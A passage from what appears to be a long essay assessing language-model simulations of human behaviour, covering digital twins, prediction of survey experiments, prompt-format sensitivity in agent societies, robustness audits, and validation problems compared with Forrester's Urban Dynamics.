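| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding a person's 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts did not bring the twins' answers significantly closer to the person's own. The 500 answers did help to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They conclude that the twins are not ready to be used in place of people and that using them now risks decisions based on "an illusion of personalization".

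Predicting individuals is hard for any method, however. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard machine-learning program on real people's answers to the same new questions. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people's answers, and it needed about 180 people's answers to do as well as the twins. The twins had no answers to the new questions, so a correlation of 0.2 is of some use to a researcher who can't afford a survey.

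Much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies comes from what they measured. Park and colleagues counted how many of a person's answers the agent matched, and an agent can match many of them by giving the most common answer to each question. Peng and colleagues' correlation compares people on one question at a time, so giving the most common answer does not raise it. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a test that also shows this difference. Researchers asked 27 language models to predict how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been right 79.3% of the time.

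Studies still disagree about whether richer descriptions help. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, agents that knew only demographic facts agreed more often with a generic simulation than with the person they represented, as Peng and colleagues had found. With the interview and survey answers in the prompt, the agents agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. A newer language model probably isn't the main reason for the difference between the studies, because Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. A likelier reason is that Park and colleagues predicted answers to one survey partly from answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues' twins faced experiments unlike anything in their descriptions. Predicting how people will respond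 to an untried policy is closer to the second task.

### How the answers go wrong

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This matters whenever a policy affects people at the extremes. Suppose a city has 100,000 tenants who would accept, on average, a 20% rent rise before moving out, and their limits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 points. A 10% rise would drive out about 2,300 of them. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, agents built from demographic facts showed 70% of the real spread, which would reduce the simulated number to about 210. With interviews and surveys, the spread rose to 87%, but the simulated number would still be only about 1,100.

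Simulated people also fit their group too well. The average correlation between a person's ideology and their other attitudes was 0.26 among Park and colleagues' participants, 0.57 among agents built from demographic facts, and 0.38 among the best-informed agents. A simulation of political polarisation that uses such agents starts with much of the polarisation built in.

Another failure is that simulated people know too much and reason too well. Many shoppers choosing between a cheap and a mid-priced camera will move toward the mid-priced one if the shop adds an expensive third. The twins did not reproduce this compromise effect. On questions with objectively correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge where people did not. Such errors matter when simulating taxes, because people often mind losing €100 more than they enjoy gaining it, and care more about money now than money later.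 To simulate a tax with a later rebate, a modeller would have to check how strongly the chosen language model shows each tendency.

Peng and colleagues found a further bias in their twins. Compared with the real participants, the twins gave answers that showed more belief that people are fair and can be trusted, more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Possible sources of the bias include the training text, the standing instructions that some models receive, and the adjustments companies make after initial training to match the preferences of human raters, which tend to reward polite and agreeable answers. A government that relied on such twins would probably underestimate public resistance to a tax or to automated decisions about job applicants.

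Recalling published research can also look like prediction. People tend to stay with whichever option applies if they do nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed by Peng and colleagues. Lehr et al. (2024) found a similar pattern in older versions of ChatGPT, which could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. A simulation validated only on famous experiments may therefore fail on new questions.

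### Predicting the results of experiments

Policymakers often need to know a group's average response, and the evidence that language models can predict this is much better. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, some participants might read an argument for a climate policy while others read something neutral, and the treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same material with a description of an invented participant, and calculated the effect from many simulated answers.

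Across 476 treatment effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85, as well as or better than human forecasters' predictions. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read in training, the correlation was 0.90. This is the strongest evidence in favour of simulated people, because it rules out recall as the main explanation. It is compatible with the weak results for twins, because a language model can be good at judging how a message will affect readers on average and still be poor at judging which readers it will affect more.

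Not every language model can predict the results of experiments. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. That is only one experiment, but GPT-3.5 made the decisions in EconAgent, Dewberry Hollow and AgentTorch's New York.

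The forecasts are also less reliable for the size of effects than for their order. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, in the German newspaper taz, reports that GPT-4 overestimated the effects roughly twofold in the version of the research published in Nature in July 2026. Human forecasters also overestimated them. GPT-4's predictions were considerably less accurate for 15 large studies that included field experiments, which test people in their ordinary lives instead of in a questionnaire.

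Policy questions often concern interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a subsidy for heat pumps might persuade homeowners but not tenants. *The AI interviewer*, a research paper on automated interviews, summarises Cui and colleagues' replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. It also cites about 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that this accuracy was lower for studies about gender or set outside the West, so the 78% is not a reliable guide to how well a model would predict the effect of a subsidy for women farmers in Kenya.

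Training a model on the results of experiments can improve its predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. For studies that were not in the training data, its predictions were 36% better aligned with people's answers than before the training. This method still needs experiments to supply the training data.

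### Two models, one survey and a new tax

Matching what people say or do today does not guarantee a good forecast of how they would react to a change. Suppose that 60% of a city's commuters drive, at a cost of €10 a day for fuel and parking, and the city is considering a charge of €5 a day. Two models describe the share who drive, in per cent, when the daily cost is c:

Model A: 70 − c

Model B: 120 − 6c

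At today's cost of €10, both models predict that 60% of commuters drive, so they fit a survey of current behaviour equally well. The €5 charge raises the cost to €15, and at that cost model A predicts that 55% will still drive, while model B predicts 30%. In a city with 100,000 commuters, the charge would raise €275,000 a day under model A and €150,000 under model B. Under model A the charge mainly raises money, whereas under model B it halves the number of drivers and the city needs buses for 30,000 more people.

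A bigger survey would not help, because everyone in it would still pay €10. The city could learn more from districts where the cost already differs. If drivers pay €8 in one district and €12 in another, model A predicts shares of 62% and 58%, and model B predicts 72% and 48%. But people in the two districts may also differ in other ways, such as how near they live to a station.

The same is true of a language model's personas. Their answers about how they travel today may be accurate because the training text contains a great deal about who drives, but their reaction to a charge depends on something those answers don't test. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, better descriptions of people improved the agents' survey answers but not their choices. Across 200 participants, agents given demographic facts matched 61% of the person's survey answers, and agents given the interview and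 surveys matched 73%. The participants had also played five economic games for real money, which involved sharing, trusting and contributing to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting their choices was 0.27 for agents given demographic facts and 0.29 for agents given the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for every player gave an error of 0.28.

The players' choices in the games were probably harder to predict than a commuting decision, because each choice depended on what the player expected a stranger to do. But the games resemble a tax more than the survey questions do, because the players' own money was at stake.

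### Is an accurate total enough?

For some purposes, a simulation can be wrong about individuals and still be useful, because the errors may cancel out across a group. A transport department needs to know how many people will drive, not whether a particular person will. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and predicts how groups of Europeans answer opinion surveys. On questions left out of its training, its predicted distribution of answers was off by 4.5 percentage points on average, meaning that 4.5% of the group would have to switch answers to match the real result. A statistical model was off by 5.1 points, and using the national figure for every group was off by 5.6. The gain over the national figure is about one percentage point, which is useful, though a planner could get most of the system's accuracy from a published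 table of national figures.

Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. In the study by Peng and colleagues, all the twins came from the same language model, and their average answer differed from the people's average by about a third of a standard deviation. They calculate that a survey of ten people would estimate the average about as accurately. They also asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the effects of five experiments on people and on twins. The effect on people fell within the experts' margin of error in all five experiments, but the effect on twins fell outside it in three. Officials may therefore find it hard to correct a simulation by instinct.

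The reply works best for ranking. If three reminder letters would raise tax payments by 1, 2 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8, the predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects and the tax office will choose the right letter. A bank tried something similar with about 330,000 real customers, using digital twins to help decide how to present its offers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, in Market Business News, reports that the new process raised the share of customers who moved their salary payments to the bank by 25% relative to its usual messages. The consultancy Oliver Wyman funded the research. Customers in the new process also received more varied messages, so it is unclear how much the twins contributed. Still, the test used real customers' decisions, unlike most simulations.

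Using the same simulation to set a budget would be a mistake, because the letters would bring in half the expected money. The tax office couldn't correct this by halving every prediction, because the size of the exaggeration varies. In the first version of Park and colleagues' study, the agents exaggerated the effect by a factor of 3.7 in an experiment on fairness and by a factor of 9 in one on power and trust. Even the ranking was wrong, since the fairness effect was slightly larger than the other among people but half its size among agents. The Spanish newspaper La Nueva España makes a similar point about elections in *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026). A party can use GPT-4 to choose between two slogans, but a forecast that doubles the shift in opinion is useless where a few votes decide a province's last seat.

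If simulated people respond in the right direction but too strongly, a simulation can predict a norm that would not form among real people. In the office with blue and green shirts, a majority pull of 0.8 let blue's 60% share drift back to half. If that were the real pull and the language model doubled it to 1.6, about 95% of the office would end up in blue.

Simulated answers can also supplement a real survey, which requires much less trust in them than replacing it. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study methods for doing this. In the simplest version, a researcher surveys 500 people, simulates the same 500 and also simulates 10,000 others. Suppose 49% of the real 500 support a policy, compared with 61% of their simulated versions and 60% of the 10,000. The simulation overstates support by 12 points among the 500, so the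 researcher subtracts 12 points from the 60% and estimates 48%.

The correction removes the language model's bias, but the gain in precision depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between people. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of simulated people, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance of the estimate by 0.2², or 4%. The 500 real respondents would then be as informative as about 521 without the simulation.

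## How much do the results change with the prompt, the model and the design?

When a simulation matches human data, the match holds for one language model, one prompt and one set of rules for who meets whom. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently. To check whether that would have changed the conclusions, researchers can change one choice and rerun the simulation without collecting new data on people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes such checks as rare, and the existing plans for them as mostly proposals.

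### One persona in three layouts

The most striking test is in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026). Two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. In each round, both choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting.

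Ye and colleagues gave each agent a persona that told it to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, adjust its strategy and stay competitive. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table, gave both players the same version, and ran each version 30 times with different random seeds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

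In October the same group published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph, 23.0% with the bullet list and 97.0% with the table. A researcher would have reported that strategic agents betray each other or that they cooperate almost perfectly, depending on which format they happened to use.

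| Language model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to bullet list | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The versions differ slightly in wording. The paragraph mentions "staying competitive" in passing, while the list and the table make it a separate instruction. This might explain Gemini's results, which were the same for the list and the table. It can't explain GPT-5.2's results, which differ by 74 points between the list and the table even though both contain the same four phrases.

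Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four opponents with fixed rules, such as one that always defects and one that copies the player's last move. Against these opponents, switching the persona from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, and switching to the table changed it by 59. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the list changed it by 75 points and the table by 1. Testing the personas one at a time would therefore have misidentified which layout had the larger effect when the two agents played each other.

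Small differences in how individual agents behave can grow when the agents respond to one another. Suppose two players cooperate until one of them defects, and both then defect for the rest of the game. If each has a 1% chance per round of defecting unprovoked, they cooperate in 91% of their choices over ten rounds, on average. If the chance is 10%, they cooperate in only 42%, so a 9-point difference in individual behaviour produces a 49-point difference in cooperation.

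Other changes had smaller effects. Calling the options "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, and changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds shifted it by at most 6 points.

### An echo chamber

The other test is a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents become active, see up to five recent posts from their neighbours, and post, repost, reply or stay silent. The network is an echo chamber if agents mostly respond to others who share their opinion. The main measure is assortativity, which is 0 if agents mix as they would by chance and 1 if they respond only to their own side.

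In May, Ye and colleagues varied how strongly the network linked like-minded agents. From the least to the most clustered network, the final assortativity was 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287. The share of responses that stayed within an agent's own group was 46% in the least clustered network and 54% in the other two. The share also depended on who held the best-connected positions, at 76% when supporters of regulation held them and 69% when opponents did.

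Ye and colleagues conclude that whether an echo chamber appears depends on the network, because 46% is less than half. But half is an arbitrary threshold when the agents fall into three groups (for, against and neutral), and assortativity was above 0 even in the least clustered network. Whether that network contains an echo chamber therefore depends on the measure, and their proposed audit does not cover the choice of measure.

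The robustness checks on minor settings did not replicate. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030, while making more agents active had no significant effect. In the October paper, again with GPT-5.2, showing more posts raised it by only 0.001, while increasing the share of active agents from 30% to 50% raised it by 0.068. Neither paper explains the difference.

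In October, Ye and colleagues also rewrote the agents' personas from bullet points into prose. With the prose personas, GPT-5.2's agents chose the same kind of action as before 99.7% of the time, but responded to the same person only 55% of the time. Assortativity fell by 0.194, more than the difference between the least and most clustered networks in May.

### Chance, design and wording

The variation in these experiments comes from chance, from the design of the simulated society and from wording that should make no difference.

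Chance also affects real societies. A real epidemic can die out in its first week by luck, so if 2 of 30 simulated epidemics do the same, a health official should know about it. More runs measure the spread in outcomes more precisely, but reporting only the average would hide a real risk. The spread is not entirely realistic, though, because its size depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the language model picks its words.

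Design choices such as who meets whom also reflect real differences, since some towns are more divided than others. If agents form an echo chamber in a clustered network but not in a mixed one, the result suggests a hypothesis about networks. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a review of 21 simulations, reports that the way agents interact can substantially affect the social behaviour that emerges. It recommends that researchers report how their choice of interaction limits what they can observe.

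Prompt format is different because it doesn't represent anything in the simulated society. If the outcome changes when a paragraph becomes a bullet list, the change is an artefact of how the language model processes text. More runs don't resolve the difference. Thirty runs with the paragraph and thirty with the list give two precise answers, 98% and 23%, and the simulation gives no basis for choosing between them.

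The boundary between design and wording is sometimes unclear. People also react to words like "exploit", so Ye and colleagues treat the description of the game as a relevant condition. They treat the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant. That is harder to defend, because social networks choose that number and a regulator could limit it.

### Stable and unstable results in an epidemic

*Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* varies the prompt for a simulation of Dewberry Hollow, an invented town where a language model decides each day whether residents stay at home as a virus spreads. The researchers changed a few words at a time and ran each version five times with 100 residents. Three of the changes made no significant difference: replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it, giving every resident a woman's name, and naming half of them Jose and the other half Maria.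 But residents who "learn" about the virus were more cautious than residents who "know" about it, and a sentence saying that they already had enough savings also changed their behaviour.

The savings sentence should matter, since a person with savings can better afford to miss work. The word "learns" is harder to classify because it suggests fresh news, which might make a real person more careful, but few people writing a prompt would think about the difference. The results for names are weaker than they look, because five runs can easily miss a moderate effect. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* reports that outcomes in the tutorial with the office shirts were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of its parts.

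A Virginia Tech dissertation of August 2026, from Williams and colleagues' group, combines these tests with a comparison of 21 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most of them, a persona's characteristics changed its decisions in the same direction, but the size of the effect differed several-fold. A model's size, version, release date and training cutoff did not predict how its residents would behave as a group, so choosing the newest or largest model does not protect against this variation. The dissertation concludes that any finding depends on both the prompt and the language model, and that such simulations are most defensible for qualitative claims.

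Itkin's curve for staying at home, fitted to answers from DeepSeek, has the same general shape as the original study's curve for GPT-3.5. But the coefficient that describes how the response levels off at high case numbers was −1.77 for DeepSeek and −0.65 for GPT-3.5.

### Matching the checks to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose an audit called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It lists eight kinds of design choice, from the language model to the size of the population, and five kinds of presentation, such as the layout of personas and the order of instructions. The number of these a researcher should vary depends on the claim. An exploratory claim that something might happen needs a check that it doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism, such as what causes polarisation, also needs tests of the agents' memory, the network and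 the rules of interaction. Policy advice needs the strictest audit, because readers may take a simulated effect for a forecast.

In the city from the previous section, 60% of 100,000 commuters drive and the council is considering a charge of €5 a day. Suppose the council simulates the charge with agents who also discuss their journeys with colleagues, and driving falls by 18 percentage points in the simulation. The council wants to announce that the charge will cut driving by at least 10 points, and to buy buses accordingly. All the results below are invented.

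The council's analysts first write down the claim and the result needed for it to still hold, in this case a fall of at least 10 points. They then list the choices they will vary and mark which ones correspond to something in the city. Before running anything, they fix the alternatives, the models and the number of runs. They report every result.

| What the analysts change | Does it correspond to something in the city? | Fall in driving |
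|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Partly | 16 to 20 points |
| Agents talk to ten colleagues instead of four | Yes | 21 points |
| Half as many agents live near a station | Yes | 8 points |
| Persona as a bullet list | No | 15 points |
| Persona as a table | No | 6 points |
| Another company's language model | No | 12 points |

TRAILS has four possible verdicts. This claim is implementation-sensitive, because turning the persona into a table makes it fail. If only the result for stations had fallen below 10, the claim would be scope-limited, and the council could make it for cities where enough people live near a station. If every result had stayed above 10, it would be robust within the tested range. It would be inconclusive if there were too few runs or alternatives to decide. In October Ye and colleagues judged their own claim about an echo chamber inconclusive, because the changes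 they measured did not show whether any condition had crossed a specified threshold.

Driving fell in every version, so the council could still make the weaker claim that the charge reduces driving. But a fall of 6 points means 6,000 commuters need another way to travel, and a fall of 21 points means 21,000 do, so the council can't use the simulation to decide how many buses to buy.

A full audit is also expensive. Testing the original design and one alternative for each of the 12 dimensions other than the language model takes 3,120 runs, with four models and 30 runs each with and without the charge. At the $30 that one run of EconAgent cost, that is about $94,000. Testing every combination would take 983,040 runs and cost about $29 million. The cheaper audit would miss cases where two changes affect the result only in combination. Ye and colleagues accept that no study can test everything,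 and ask researchers to focus on the choices most relevant to the claim and report what they left untested. A claim that an audit found robust could still be false. Both of the previous section's models of the charge could pass, although one predicts a small response and the other a large one.

### Parameters with names and ranges

Sensitivity analysis of a feedback model is easier to interpret. In the first section's invented city, which has land for 300,000 homes, the housing stock settles at 150,000 if homes last 50 years on average. If we know only that the average is between 40 and 60 years, the stock settles between 112,500 and 175,000, and the city's demolition records can narrow that range.

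Prompts don't vary along a scale. For example, no layout lies halfway between a paragraph and a table, and no records show which layout is correct. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* points out that there are endless ways to express the same meaning, so a researcher who has tried ten prompts can't claim to have covered the range of possible wordings.

Some choices in feedback models can't be varied over a range either. A modeller either includes a land limit or leaves it out, and a simulated city without one grows forever. But a reader can see from the equation that the limit is missing and object, whereas hardly anyone reading four sensible bullet points would suspect that their layout could change the result by 75 points.

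An average-agent model recovers part of this advantage. Itkin fits a curve to a language model's answers, which gives a named coefficient for levelling off that a modeller can vary between −0.65 and −1.77. That range comes from only two language models and one prompt.

### Possible remedies

Averaging over several language models can hide disagreement between them. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the echo-chamber personas as prose, the share of responses within an agent's own group fell by 5.1 points with GPT-5.2 and 2.3 with Gemini, and rose by 1.0 with Claude and 7.2 with DeepSeek. Each change was statistically significant, but their average is a rise of 0.2 points, which looks like no effect. *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling* (2026) suggests using the variation across models and prompts to describe uncertainty when several combinations give plausible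 results. This is more informative than an average, but language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors, and the true value may lie outside the range of their answers.

Calibrating each model to real data would make them agree about how many people drive today, but not about how many would drive after the charge, as with the previous section's two models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares simulated players with participants in real experiments. The simulation reproduced some of the collective pattern, but the agents' rules for when to cooperate differed from people's. Levels of cooperation also differed markedly between families of models and between closely related variants, so a modeller would have to calibrate again after each update. Someone who tries enough prompt wordings will also eventually find one that fits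 the data by luck.

Researchers could instead report only the findings that hold under every change. This is the most cautious remedy, and it fits the dissertation's conclusion that the method is weakest for the quantitative claims modellers most often want to make. But a stable finding can still be wrong. In *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling*, relationships generated by language models had the direction expected from the literature in only 46% to 68% of the cases chosen in advance. The remaining findings may also be ones that nobody doubted. In the invented city, the only claim left is that a charge reduces driving, which the council presumably already believed when it proposed the charge.

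## Do these simulations repeat the validation problems of Urban Dynamics?

Many of the doubts about language-model simulations were raised more than fifty years ago about Forrester's city model. Critics complained that the modeller had supplied the behaviour himself, that the results depended on a few details, and that a plausible picture of a city proved little. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) write in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* that each new wave of computational methods, including the current one, revives the hope of finding universal laws of social life. Language models ease some of the old problems and worsen others, so it helps to consider each complaint separately when judging whether the hope is better founded this time.

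### The case against Forrester's city

Planners who built urban models in the 1960s mostly gave some weight to two rules, parsimony and independence. Parsimony means preferring the model that explains the same facts with fewer parts. Independence means testing a model on data that played no role in building it, ideally from another city. Batty and Torrens (2001), in *Modelling complexity*, call *Urban Dynamics* perhaps the clearest break with that tradition. Forrester did not calibrate the model to any data, and he drew its many relationships from casual knowledge and observation. The only validation was that the simulated city resembled the inner areas of American cities at the time.

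Resemblance was an easy test to pass. Even the invented city in the first section grows fast and then levels off, as many real cities have. Forrester's contemporaries seldom met the standard of independence either. According to Batty and Torrens, modellers rarely tried a model on a second city. One later project ran the same land-use and transport models on different places, but its results were inconclusive because the data and software were incompatible.

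A more damaging complaint was that Forrester drew the model's boundary around the inner city. People could move in and out, but nothing that happened in the city changed conditions outside it, so the model could not show suburbs gaining or losing from the city's policies.

An invented city has 50,000 low-paid workers, 10,000 of them unemployed. The city demolishes the homes of 6,000 unemployed workers, who move to a neighbouring town that has no work for them. Employers build on the cleared land and hire 1,000 of the unemployed workers who stayed. Unemployment among the city's low-paid workers falls from 20% to 6.8% (3,000 of 44,000). Counting the workers who moved, it falls only to 18% (9,000 of 50,000).

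Two officials could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the demolition worked if they disagree about whose unemployment matters. Forrester also looked at other outcomes, such as how many poor workers moved up into better jobs, but he counted them only inside the city. A modeller who draws the boundary at the city limits treats the people who leave as if they don't matter, without ever having to write that down.

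In *Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (1972), the sociologist Jaeckel argued that readers should judge a model's predictions by the assumptions that determine them, so he varied the assumptions to see which ones controlled the results. He studied the basic rates of change in industry and housing, the multipliers for competition over scarce land, the pressures that move people through the city, and the ratio of poor workers to jobs. He also tried a different account of how industry renews itself and examined whether a closed system suited the problem. Other early critics found that minor changes to a few relationships and parameters produced results quite different from those behind Forrester's recommendations. For a policy adviser, this is a more serious problem than missing data, because the advice could change with the shape of a curve that nobody had measured.

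In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published a broader attack, *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, which listed seven faults in large urban models. They tried to do too much at once, were too coarse for the questions planners asked, needed enormous amounts of data, did not always work as their builders claimed, were too complicated to understand, depended on the quirks of computer calculation, and cost too much. Lee wanted planners to start from a particular problem and keep their models simple. *Urban Modeling Traditions*, by O'Neill, Rahmanadad and colleagues, reports that after such criticism, work on many integrated models of land use and transport retreated to universities, and that interest in broad urban models revived only in the late 1990s. A simulation of a billion people has several of the faults Lee listed. By his standard, the most promising of the recent simulations is probably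 the one of the graduation ceremony, which began with a stadium that officials needed to empty.

Some people defended *Urban Dynamics* by saying it was meant to raise the level of debate about the inner city, not to provide an operational simulation. This is hard to reconcile with Forrester's recommendation to demolish slum housing. Batty and Torrens observe that modellers usually make the same defence for complex models that they cannot validate in the traditional way. The Light Society and WhatIf papers now make this defence too.

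### Confidence, one test at a time

A better reply from system dynamics modellers was that the critics wanted the wrong kind of proof. Forrester and his MIT colleague Peter Senge argued in 1980 that no single test can validate a model of a social system. They said confidence grows gradually as the model passes more tests, which should cover its structure and policy advice as well as its output.

Such tests work even on the one-line housing model from the first section, in which builders add 3,000 homes a year and the city demolishes 2% of the stock. To test a parameter, the modeller compares the 2% with demolition records. To test extreme conditions, the modeller sets the stock to zero, and demolition stops, as it should. But when all the land is full, the equation still adds 3,000 homes a year, so the model fails this test and needs a land limit. To test the boundary, the modeller adds a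 suburb and checks whether the policy advice changes. If the model does something unexpected, the modeller finds the cause in the equations, then looks for the same behaviour in real cities.

In 1996 another system dynamics modeller, Yaman Barlas, explained why tests of a model's output mean little until its structure has passed its own tests. Users can judge a formula by its output if it only has to forecast. But a model meant to explain how a city works has to produce the right output for the right reasons, because people will use it to decide what to change.

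Validating a model by gradually building confidence in it is a good answer to critics who wanted only a statistical fit. It does not settle the case for *Urban Dynamics*, though, because critics attacked the model's boundary, and confidence grows only if someone tests the model. *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension*, a conference abstract from within the field, describes system dynamics modellers' lack of interest in testing Forrester's city model as surprising. Its comparison of the model with cities in the United States and the developing world challenged the model's structure and assumptions. O'Neill and colleagues, who also presented their work to system dynamics modellers, still recommend that future urban models give priority to calibration against real data.

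### How 35 simulations checked themselves

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg examined how researchers have validated LLM-agent simulations. They searched a bibliographic database in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to simulate human social behaviour. These include Smallville, Dewberry Hollow and the social media simulator OASIS. EconAgent is not included, nor is the study of 1,052 interviewed Americans, whose agents never interact.

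The review classified 35 studies by their main method of validation, and some had more than one. Twelve relied mainly on judges, 14 on resemblance to well-known social patterns, and 12 on comparison with data from people. Including supporting checks, 16 compared their simulation with human data. Fifteen relied on subjective checks alone.

The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), crowdworkers, or another language model. Some studies asked GPT-4 whether a conversation between language models seemed human, which is circular. Human judges are not much more reliable. In an earlier version of the review, Larooij and Törnberg point out that a weak simulation can easily pass such a test if the researchers show judges one text at a time instead of simulated and human texts side by side.

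*Urban Dynamics* also reproduced known patterns. The main support for Dewberry Hollow was similar, in that its simulated residents stayed at home and quarantined much as people did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Language models add a difficulty that Forrester didn't face, because they may reproduce a pattern by repeating research about it from their training text.

Comparing the simulations with human data is a much better test, and it often shows that they are less lifelike than the judges thought. OASIS reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a comment influences later readers, but its agents followed the herd more than people do. Simulated posts and conversations also tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate than real ones.

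Even these studies rarely achieved operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate for its stated purpose. For example, a researcher might build a simulated social network to find out whether a different ranking of posts would reduce hostility, then test it by showing that simulated posts use similar words to real ones. But the answer depends on which posts people share, how they react to what they see and whom they stop following, and similar wording is not evidence that the simulation gets these behaviors right. Larooij and Törnberg found this mismatch between purpose and test in several of the studies.

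Most of the 35 also relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg connect this to cost, using an example in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model. With the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025, at 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, a run costs $5. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, a run costs $100. Larooij and Törnberg put the cost of 1,000 GPT-4.1 runs at half a million dollars, but their own prices give $100,000, which is still more than most research groups can spend on checking one model. Ten runs with the cheapest model, however, would cost only $50, so cost is not a good reason to report a single run.

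The review is limited because one person did all the coding, many of the studies were preprints, and the search is now a year and a half old. Its evidence is also too weak to support Larooij and Törnberg's conclusion that such simulations can apparently contribute neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings. The counts show that early studies mostly failed to demonstrate validity, but later ones might be able to. Researchers can strictly test at least the average responses of language models, as they did with GPT-4's predictions for unpublished survey experiments, although no agents interacted in those experiments. Larooij and Törnberg themselves see a use for simulations in trying out ideas at an early stage.

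### A law that coin tosses obey

EconAgent, the simulated economy of 100 households, reproduces Okun's law, the link between rising unemployment and falling output. This resemblance to real economies can mislead, because the model's equations guarantee it even when households toss a coin to decide whether to work. In the coin-toss version, about half the households are out of work in a typical month, which is unrealistic, yet the correlation for Okun's law is stronger than the one GPT-3.5 agents produced. Itkin proposes a general test based on the coin toss. Before accepting a pattern as evidence, the researcher replaces the agents with something that has no behaviour and checks whether the pattern survives.

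The correlation also measures only how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. In EconAgent, output falls by about 1% for each percentage point that unemployment rises. The usual rule of thumb for the United States is about 2%, partly because firms in a recession also cut hours and get less done per hour. Comparing the slopes would have shown this difference.

Another of the 35 reviewed studies supported its simulated social network with the friendship paradox, which is that people tend to have fewer friends than their friends do. Suppose Ann is friends with Bob, Cleo and Dan, who have no other friends. The four have 1.5 friends each on average. Ann's friends have one friend each, and the other three people's only friend, Ann, has three, so the average for friends is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5. In this averaged form, the paradox holds in any network where some members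 have more friends than others, whether the members are people or simulated agents.

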